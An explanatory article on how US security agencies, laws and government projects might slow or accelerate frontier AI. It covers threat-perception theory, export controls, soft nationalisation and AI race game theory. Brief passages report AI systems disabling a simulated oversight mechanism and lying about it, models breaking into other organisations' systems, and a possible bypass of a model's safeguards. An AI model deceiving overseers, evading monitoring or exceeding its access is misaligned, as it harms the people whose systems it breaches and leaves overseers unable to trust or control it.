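# How governments and militaries might slow or shape the development of general AI, and how they judge the threat

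## What governments can do about frontier AI, and what counts as a threat

Government control of frontier AI means using state power to slow, steer or supervise the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Private companies build almost all of these systems, and states have so far supervised those companies lightly. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, which had similar strategic importance but in which the state played a large role.

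Some people who want general AI to arrive more slowly, or under firmer control, hope that armed forces, intelligence agencies and related departments will bring this about. Slowing an industry takes legal authority over it, information about what it is building, and a motive strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks. Legislatures have authority but move slowly, and researchers have information but cannot compel anyone. On this view, security institutions are the most likely to have all three before general AI exists. This may be wrong, because they could lack any of the three. Even an agency that had all three might use them to get the technology sooner.

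### Narrow AI, general AI and frontier models

Narrow AI is software built for one kind of task. A program that guides a missile to its target may do so better than any human pilot, but it can't draft a letter. General AI, or AGI, here means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A single such system could write software, prepare a legal brief and plan a chemistry experiment to a professional standard. Definitions differ mainly in how capable a system must be to qualify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse's definition also covers all cognitive areas. Officials using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether general AI has arrived,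 even if they accept the same test results.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic offered to the public in 2026, was a frontier model in the middle of that year. The models that qualify change as AI improves, which makes rules about them awkward to draft, because a rule needs a fixed measure.

A government can intervene when a model is trained, when it is released, and when people and organisations use it. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and often takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. A company can release a model by giving outsiders access through its own servers or by publishing the weights so that anyone can run a copy.

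A ban on one stage of a model's development or use leaves the other stages unrestricted. If a state forbids a release, the company can still train the model and use it internally, including for research on its successor. Hastings-Woodhouse places several of the gravest dangers before release: a thief could steal the weights, the developers could misuse the model, or a sufficiently powerful system could copy itself off the company's hardware before training ends. Similarly, an army can refuse to let a model choose targets without delaying the next model. Limits on training, or on the chips, money and staff it needs, are the direct way to slow general AI. Limits on release and use work indirectly, by cutting the income that pays for further training, and may have little effect on a company with patient investors.

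### How officials judge a threat

Threat perception is a decision-maker's judgement that some actor or thing can do harm and may do it. The best-known formula for it comes from the American political scientist J. David Singer, who published it in 1958 in a paper on disarmament. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence sector's stock equation back to that paper and quotes the original wording:

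"Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent"

Because perceived threat is estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, it is zero if either term is zero. An increase in capability also raises the perceived threat more when its owner looks hostile, which is why British planners worry little about French nuclear submarines. Both terms are estimates, so an official can misjudge either. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat instead faded because the perceived intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

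Later scholars proposed different components of threat. *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Miguel, 2013) reviews the main schools. Classical realists, who see politics as a struggle for power, hold that differences in power are enough to create fear. In 1987, Stephen Walt named four sources of threat: a state's total resources, its nearness, its offensive capability and how aggressive others think it is. The literature also describes the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safe make others feel less safe and respond in kind. All of these theories assume that the danger comes from a state.

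Threat formulas that multiply capability by intent, such as Singer's, are a poor fit for a technology. Model weights on a disk have no hostile purpose, and an official who enters zero for intent gets a threat of zero however capable the model is. The official could instead use the intent of a person who might misuse the model, such as a terrorist who wants a pathogen. Singer's formula then works unchanged, with the model adding to the capability of someone already hostile. The formula works just as well with the intent of a rival state that might build the system first.

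Governments can also judge the threat by how a system behaves, though this is harder. Bengio and colleagues call a system's tendency to use its capabilities in a particular way its "propensity". They treat a propensity to act against human intentions as a condition for losing control of the system, separate from its capabilities. A system can have such a propensity without malice. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fit its training but wasn't the one its makers intended.

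A government can also assess a threat without considering intent. Greenhough notes that Singer's equation closely resembles the usual formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of an event by its impact. That formula works for reactor accidents and dam failures, and it would work for an AI accident if anyone could estimate the probability.

Which of these readings officials adopt affects the policies they favor. An official who fears terrorists will want to restrict release. One who fears a rival state has reason to favor guarding the weights and perhaps training faster, while one who fears the system's own propensities has reason to favor delaying training until tests improve. Security institutions have staff and methods for studying adversaries, so they will probably be quickest to adopt the readings that involve a human enemy.

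Oren (2025), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, doubts that leaders calculate in this way. He concludes from memoirs, diaries and declassified conversations that leaders experience danger as imagined harm, and that this experience changes from one moment to the next. The danger may seem real or merely in the mind, familiar or unfamiliar, controllable or not. His main case is Kan Naoto, Japan's prime minister during the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Kan had supported nuclear power, but after a week of sleeping in his office and privately contemplating the evacuation of Tokyo, he concluded that the way to be safe was to give it up. One leader's memoir cannot establish a general rule, and Oren is cautious about the causal link. The case does show a head of government treating a technology as a threat to his country's survival after an accident had begun, with no enemy involved.

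Officials can also be persuaded that something is a threat. Scholars use the term securitisation for the process by which an issue becomes accepted as a security emergency that justifies exceptional measures.

### Visible, demonstrated and speculative threats

A visible threat is a harm that has already happened and that people have noticed. Fraud committed with AI is a clear example. Bengio and colleagues list AI-enabled scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well-documented harms, although data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

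A demonstrated threat is a dangerous capability that a test has revealed but that has not yet caused harm. In laboratory trials that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. Nobody was hurt and the instruction invited extreme behaviour, so a sceptical official could easily discount the result. Developers have sometimes acted on weaker evidence than this. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

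A speculative threat is supported by arguments or trends, but has not yet occurred. The standard example is lasting loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Calling a threat speculative describes the evidence for it, not its likelihood.

Parts of a speculative threat can still be demonstrated, as with loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to it, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three raters scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, covered the property's full range, and had a result that would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a grade that describes the quality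 and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and two studies of replication had conflicting results. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so the grades don't account for newer models.

The most troublesome finding for governments is that no study scored high on whether its results would carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly do so. Researchers cannot, for example, release a self-replicating system to find out whether it spreads. An official who insists on realistic proof may therefore have to wait for an accident to provide it. The best case would be a warning shot, an incident that does limited harm and shows that much worse is possible.

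Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for firm data, they may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma."

### What US law permits

No general federal statute requires a licence to train a frontier model. The executive branch instead has powers that Congress and past presidents created for other purposes.

| Power | Training | Release | Use |
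|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by diverting chips; also reporting duties | No direct power | Can put defence orders first |
| Export controls | Abroad, through chips | Where foreigners would gain access | By foreign nationals, even inside the US |
| Supply-chain risk designation | No | No | In defence work |
| Procurement terms | Only as a condition of sale | Only as a condition of sale | By government |
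| Secrecy and classification | Mainly in government work | For covered information | For covered information |
| Emergency economic powers | Where foreign parties take part | Where foreign parties take part | Where foreign parties take part |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to get military goods made. It lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government might use the Act to stop private training by claiming so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Act itself could make it harder, since the President may control the general distribution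 of a material in the civilian market only after finding it scarce, critical and essential to defence. The government could equally use the same powers to speed up a project it favoured.

The Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, this was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, but it did not require companies to run any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

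Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. Its limits on advanced chips affect AI training in other countries, especially China. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats that as a "deemed export" to the person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident.

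The first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model was a June 2026 directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The analysis warns that a company can breach such a control even if no foreign national logs in, if its internal tools or automated agents pass a foreign employee's requests to the model. Deemed-export rules may also affect training, because laboratories employ foreign nationals to build their next models. Export rules generally do not apply to technology and software that a developer has already published, so a government that wants to control a model's weights this way has to act before their release.

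A supply-chain risk designation bars a supplier from some or all defence work. The main defence statute lets the department exclude a company from contracts for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence or weapons. The department must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress described the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system, but the department has since applied the designation to Anthropic, an American company. The designation does not stop a company from training models or selling them to the public.

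A government can set terms for the AI it buys without first finding that the AI is dangerous. It can ask for tests, security measures or limits on use, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract. These terms can also influence how a developer trains a model. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which a developer may find easiest to meet during training. How much influence the government has as a buyer depends on how much the company wants its business. Writers use the term "soft nationalisation" for cases where rules, contracts and pressure accumulate until the state effectively controls a private AI company without owning it.

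US secrecy law gives the government limited power over private AI. The executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which ordinarily excludes a private laboratory's model weights. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can bar private inventors from disclosing their inventions, but it works through patent applications, which companies do not file for methods they keep as trade secrets. AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapon design information from the moment anyone creates it.

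Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President may block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that originates wholly or largely abroad. President Biden used the Act in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models on American servers. The Act gives the President little power over an American company that trains a model at home with American money.

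### Who holds the powers and the information

The Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces, makes supply-chain risk findings and can place priority orders under the Defense Production Act. It has an obvious reason to want capable models, and would have reason to slow their development only if it judged that they endangered the country or its forces.

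Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA study foreign states and their technology, and can quickly warn national leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a message system set up in 1959 that in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By her account, any government official could write a CRITIC message, which the NSA then transmitted. Under that rule, an engineer at a private laboratory who saw something alarming in a training run could not send one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an adapted channel for the case in which the state runs the AI project itself.

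Other parts of government have technical knowledge of the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute, and the US one was renamed in 2025. Both began with no legal power to stop a release and relied on the companies' cooperation. Both test frontier models. In 2025, for example, the British institute tested two models of that period on tasks an AI system would need to master to replicate itself. The models did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly on the other tasks.

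The Commerce Department comes closest to having both information and authority, since it houses the American testing centre and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its job also includes promoting American business.

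## The view that security agencies will take control before general AI arrives

No single American agency yet has the authority, information and motive to slow general AI. Some writers expect the security agencies to gain all three in time, because states rarely leave decisive weapons in private hands.

### From rising capability to state control

On this view, each generation of frontier models can do more of the work that armed forces and spies care about, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. At some point, defence and intelligence analysts recognise the models' military value. They do so before elected politicians because they study the balance of power for a living, while politicians attend to what already worries voters. The analysts warn their superiors, and the state then takes over or restricts the work of any company building general AI, as it would with a company building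 nuclear weapons.

Seeing general AI as a source of power would be enough to make officials want to take it over, even if they did not believe that a system could escape human control. A government that wants this power will also want to deny it to rivals, terrorists and perhaps its own companies, which means restricting who may build the technology. This might make development safer even if nobody intended that, because fewer independent projects would mean fewer chances for someone to build a dangerous system carelessly or use one maliciously. Governments can also usually be more patient than companies.

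Control could begin informally. Officials might visit each leading laboratory, ask to follow its progress and mention the laws on exporting military technology. A company would gain little by refusing, and the officials could seek formal powers once general AI seemed close.

Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and moderately slowed the spread of missile technology, but they failed to contain cryptography. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which a state can find and count much as it can uranium enrichment equipment. The finished weights, however, are a file that anyone can copy, like encryption software. These precedents therefore suggest that governments could control training more easily than they could control a model whose weights are already public.

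Events in 2026 give little support to the idea that security analysts will notice first. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026), public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. METR, a non-profit research group, later studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. Intelligence agencies may know more than they disclose, but even analysts who are good at anticipating what foreign states will do can depend on American companies to tell them about American models.

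### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected startling advances in 2025 and 2026, then the first frightening demonstrations, perhaps a model that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems on its own. Scientists, executives and officials would then agree that general AI was near. Around 2026 or 2027, the Pentagon and Congress would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for it. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

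Aschenbrenner bases the timing on early 2020. In a few weeks the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income. He expects the response to AI to be just as late, crude and large. But people were already dying of Covid when Congress acted, so the comparison is better evidence for a fast response to a visible threat than to a danger still ahead.

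Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why the state would have to step in. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect its model weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in existence. He expects a period in which developers must decide within days, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run while a rival may be catching up. He thinks regulation would be too slow for that period, though he admits he is not confident that a government project would handle it competently.

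Aschenbrenner is also an AI investor (Axios, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*), so he has a financial interest in the technology he describes as decisive. Axios also reported his prediction that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Two years later, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin considered it entirely possible that the Chinese government was stealing model weights, though this was his judgement rather than a documented theft.

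As of early December 2026, the alarming demonstrations in Aschenbrenner's forecast, or something close to them, have occurred. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases disclosed between July and September in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems, in several cases during security tests. The political response has differed from his forecast. In September President Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The companies have not merged either, and on 19 November Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public.

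The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not yet failed. It would also be hard to disprove, because Aschenbrenner allows that the companies might stay private and work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. A supporter of the forecast could then call a few large classified contracts the start of the Project. A merger of the leading companies, a single research team at a secure site and trillions in public money would be much clearer evidence.

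### Soft nationalisation

Others expect soft nationalisation through many small steps and think an outright takeover is unrealistic. Frontier AI has drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding and employs tens of thousands of people. Several leading laboratories are part of corporations such as Google and Meta, whose other businesses depend on them, and shareholders and courts would resist a seizure for years. American policymakers also tend to credit competition for the country's lead, and would fear losing that lead if they ended competition.

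The proponents' main reason is that a takeover would add little, because a government worried about cyberattacks or Chinese access can address both without owning anything. They list thirteen sets of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. The table groups most of them and adds the stage of a model's life that each would mainly affect.

| Measure | Mild form | Severe form | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
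| Oversight and management | Regular reports, advisers | Officials on the board, state approval of executives | All |
| Limits on development | Notice of large training runs | Ban on runs above a threshold | Training |
| Limits on computing power | Register of chips | State ownership of the main data centres | Mostly training |
| Limits on customers and uses | Identity checks, reports of misuse | A state agency as sole distributor | Release and use |
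| Staff and research | Security clearances | State employment, classified research | Mostly training |
| Security and containment | Outside security audits | A government-held off switch | All |
| Ownership | Minority stake | Full purchase | All, through voting power |

The Cairo Review's article, written after the government and Anthropic had clashed over military use and over Fable 5, concludes that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation but that soft nationalisation was "already underway". In the escalation it describes, the government first gains visibility through reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then makes permission conditional, giving officials a say over risky deployments and perhaps over training runs. Next, it builds the companies into its own operations through classified work, defence contracts and priority access to hardware.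 Seizure becomes a serious option only in a crisis or if these measures disappoint the government.

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington further toward taking control. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold, for instance in biological engineering. Officials might learn of a major training run too late. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access. China might achieve a breakthrough. Neither of the last two favours slower development, because military dependence would give the state a reason to keep models available and a Chinese breakthrough would give it a reason to hurry.

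Critics say the term "soft nationalisation" is too broad, since most American industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them softly nationalised. A more substantial objection is that legal and financial obstacles deter a government only while it is moderately worried. If leaders became convinced that superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, was a year away and might decide who ruled the world, they would probably find the money and rewrite the law. The main difference between the two models is how frightened officials become, and how fast. If concern builds over several years, officials have time to try milder measures, and how well those work will affect whether anyone proposes a takeover.

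### What a fully centralised project would involve

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a successful American national project would probably also have to prevent unauthorised development elsewhere, by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. It leaves open what would persuade companies and allied countries to join, and whether there should be one very large project or several under common direction.

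Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise, but sets out how to make such a project safer. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals. They would also report whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability, or when the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better algorithms, had grown by a set factor. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated colleague, who would be kept away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and a credible alarm would reach the project's board within hours. The President could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks and could not be shut down remotely. A saboteur could abuse the right to stop work,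 so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and an internal team quickly reviews the request.

Each model would pass through checkpoints before and after pretraining (the long first stage of training), before staff used it for their own research, and before it gained access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The board would be a civilian body of technical experts, and Congress would make its votes binding. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where American regulators expect evidence that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable case for models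 much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that a project following these rules would probably have to pause.

### Whether control would mean slowing

A single project with no domestic rival could set one threshold for stopping that applies to everyone, and could keep to it more easily than competing companies can. Companies set their own thresholds and are tempted to loosen them when a rival pulls ahead.

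An American government project would still have foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that any such project would aim to get general AI before the country's adversaries do. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI. Aschenbrenner says that whoever runs the Project must build general AI fast, though he would give up some of the American lead to work on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that even with checkpoints, leaders might be tempted to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive, for fear that an adversary would overtake them.

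A national project could also worsen other states' fears. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares private, national and allied projects and finds that other states may expect a national project to use its AI against them. It also finds that a US-led partnership of allies would be less secure than a national project but probably safer and harder to misuse, because several governments would share decisions over one training site.

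The proponents of soft nationalisation do not expect the United States to slow frontier development unless an international agreement also binds China. In their hypothetical scenarios, whether the government speeds up or restricts work depends on the danger officials see, and has little to do with how much control the state takes. In one, American intelligence learns in 2029 that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, and the US government puts its own people on company boards to speed up military work. In another, a biotechnology company discovers in 2035 how to design exceptionally lethal viruses, and the government takes tighter control, buying the company and banning the research.

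Even if the government owned part of an AI company, that would not necessarily affect the company's AI training. CoinGape reported that Trump, who continued to reject a slowdown, told *TIME* the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. His precedent was the chipmaker Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the shares and received no board seat.

### Money and staff

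The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4 per cent of American national income at their peaks, a comparison that The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* takes from Aschenbrenner. Today that would be about $100 billion a year, roughly what investors have committed annually to Stargate, a single private data-centre programme. Anthropic has reportedly promised at least $518 billion for computing over the next decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026). A state project on the Apollo scale would therefore be about the size of one of the companies' larger ventures.

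Congress can find more money when it is frightened, as it did in 2020, and the state could use contracts to steer private spending instead of replacing it. Buying the companies would cost far more. Anthropic's market value settled at around $1.3 trillion soon after its listing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That is about thirteen years of Apollo-scale spending for one company.

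Staff may be a tighter limit on a takeover. The people who know how to train frontier models work for the companies, and Aschenbrenner's plan would subject them to extreme vetting, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave, which some would presumably refuse. The Cairo Review describes the same difficulty in China, where a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to state computing power. A clumsy takeover might slow general AI by accident, but it would not slow laboratories in other countries.

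### Slowing by other routes

In August and September 2026, AI companies slowed some frontier development without a security agency taking control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

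Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, Scripps News reported. Anthropic is using the time to move engineers to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights.

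Those who think only the state can slow AI can reasonably reply that companies' pauses are short, voluntary and reversible. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that pauses for six weeks of the year still makes nearly as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

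Outsiders also cannot check the pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. It kept selling new model versions in the meantime. About 80 per cent of its computing commitments reportedly cannot be cancelled, which gives it a strong reason to resume. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), judges even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

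Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes legislation rather than relying on goodwill. It would include mandatory testing and, as WPXI reported, a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The weaknesses of voluntary pauses are a good argument for compelling companies, but civilian regulators can do that as well as security agencies.

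Some governments already have legal powers over AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand information, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers mainly affect the release of models and would not stop a company from training its next model in its home country. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires developers to have a licence to train a model.

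A federal law could go further, and the elections of November 2026 made one more likely. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, because several Republican senators also want action and four in five Americans favour safety rules even if they slow development. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin considers very difficult for a strong bill. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to secure their models' weights against Chinese theft before they train more powerful models. Such a law would restrict training directly, and members of Congress could vote for it because they fear China, even if they disagree about whether general AI is dangerous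 in itself.

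## The view that military interest speeds development up

Fear of China may help to pass a law that restricts training, but it may also make the government want more capable models sooner. Some writers think the second effect will be stronger. If they are right, the security agencies that some people hope will slow general AI are the institutions most likely to speed it up.

### The security dilemma in AI

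Suppose the American armed forces buy an AI system that finds flaws in software, intending to repair their own networks. Chinese officials see that the system would also find flaws in China's networks, so they build something similar. American officials then take this as proof that they were right to start. This security dilemma can arise even if neither government wants a conflict, because each only has to doubt the other's intentions.

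AI makes such doubts worse because nobody can count it the way they count aircraft or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rival states may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both might enter a war expecting to win. They may also fear that the balance of power is about to shift. If general AI could quickly lead to superintelligence, a lead of a few months might become decisive, and the state behind would have reason to act while it still could.

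The dilemma is milder when a technology helps defenders more than attackers, because a state can then arm itself without frightening its neighbours as much. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether AI does this. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured attacks, which arguably favours defence. The same paper questions whether "arms race" is the right term for what may be ordinary modernisation. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, since AI has so many civilian uses, but agree that it could include an arms race in military applications.

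### The defence department's strategy of January 2026

The US defence department itself uses the term "AI arms race". In a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told every part of the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that the department needs systems whose components it can replace as fast as companies improve them.

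The department wants to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a primary criterion when it buys AI. A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes testing and evaluation. New AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Hegseth also asked the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a system pursues the aims its makers intend.

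Almost all of this concerns the use of models. The memo sets no target for building general AI and orders no frontier training run. Hegseth plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are already spending, and he prefers competition between small teams to central planning. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's single national project. The memo affects training indirectly, because a large customer that insists on the newest models rewards companies for releasing them often. Because the 30 days start at public release, a company that holds a model back for safety reasons also keeps it from the armed forces, which gives the department a reason to object.

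Hegseth justified the strategy by arguing, in a speech quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*, that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both claims could be true, because a state can buy military AI quickly without trying to build superintelligence. But Chinese planners who read the memo may not make that distinction, which would give them a reason to start the race that Rendall and colleagues hope to avoid.

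### A game between two states

A simple game shows how two states can end up racing even though both would prefer not to. Each state either restrains its development of general AI or races to build it first. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other state's payoffs are symmetric.

| This state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
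| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise whether or not the other kept its own.

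If leaders come to fear losing control of the system they are building, the payoff from winning alone falls from 4 to 2. A state whose rival restrains then does better to restrain too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual restraint is now stable, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is also still stable, because a state that stopped alone would fall from 1 to 0. Each state's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks the rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

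The technology and the rival's strength are the same in both versions of the game, so the leaders' estimate of the danger decides which one they are playing. But both governments have to share the fear. If American leaders value winning alone at 2 and Chinese leaders still value it at 4, China will race whatever the United States does, and the best American reply is to race too.

Some economists reach the pessimistic result by leaving this fear out of their calculations. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so by this definition a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula omits the harm an uncontrolled system could do, because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control as a later one.

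In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include that harm in a model of two states seeking superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing avoids it. If leaders think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, and the two states are nearly level, both race. If they think the harm would be very large, both pause. Between these extremes, the states may face the trust problem described above, or the leading state may pause while the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing is rational in more cases when the winner's advantage is smaller or when states are unsure that anyone can build superintelligence.

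Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls among their evidence. Two of the seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters. The people who sign letters and answer polls also don't set defence policy. Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, which suggests that he is still playing the first game, at least on military use.

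An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gives another reason for caution. In it, 338 participants played two-player races. In each round a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent did not detectably change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

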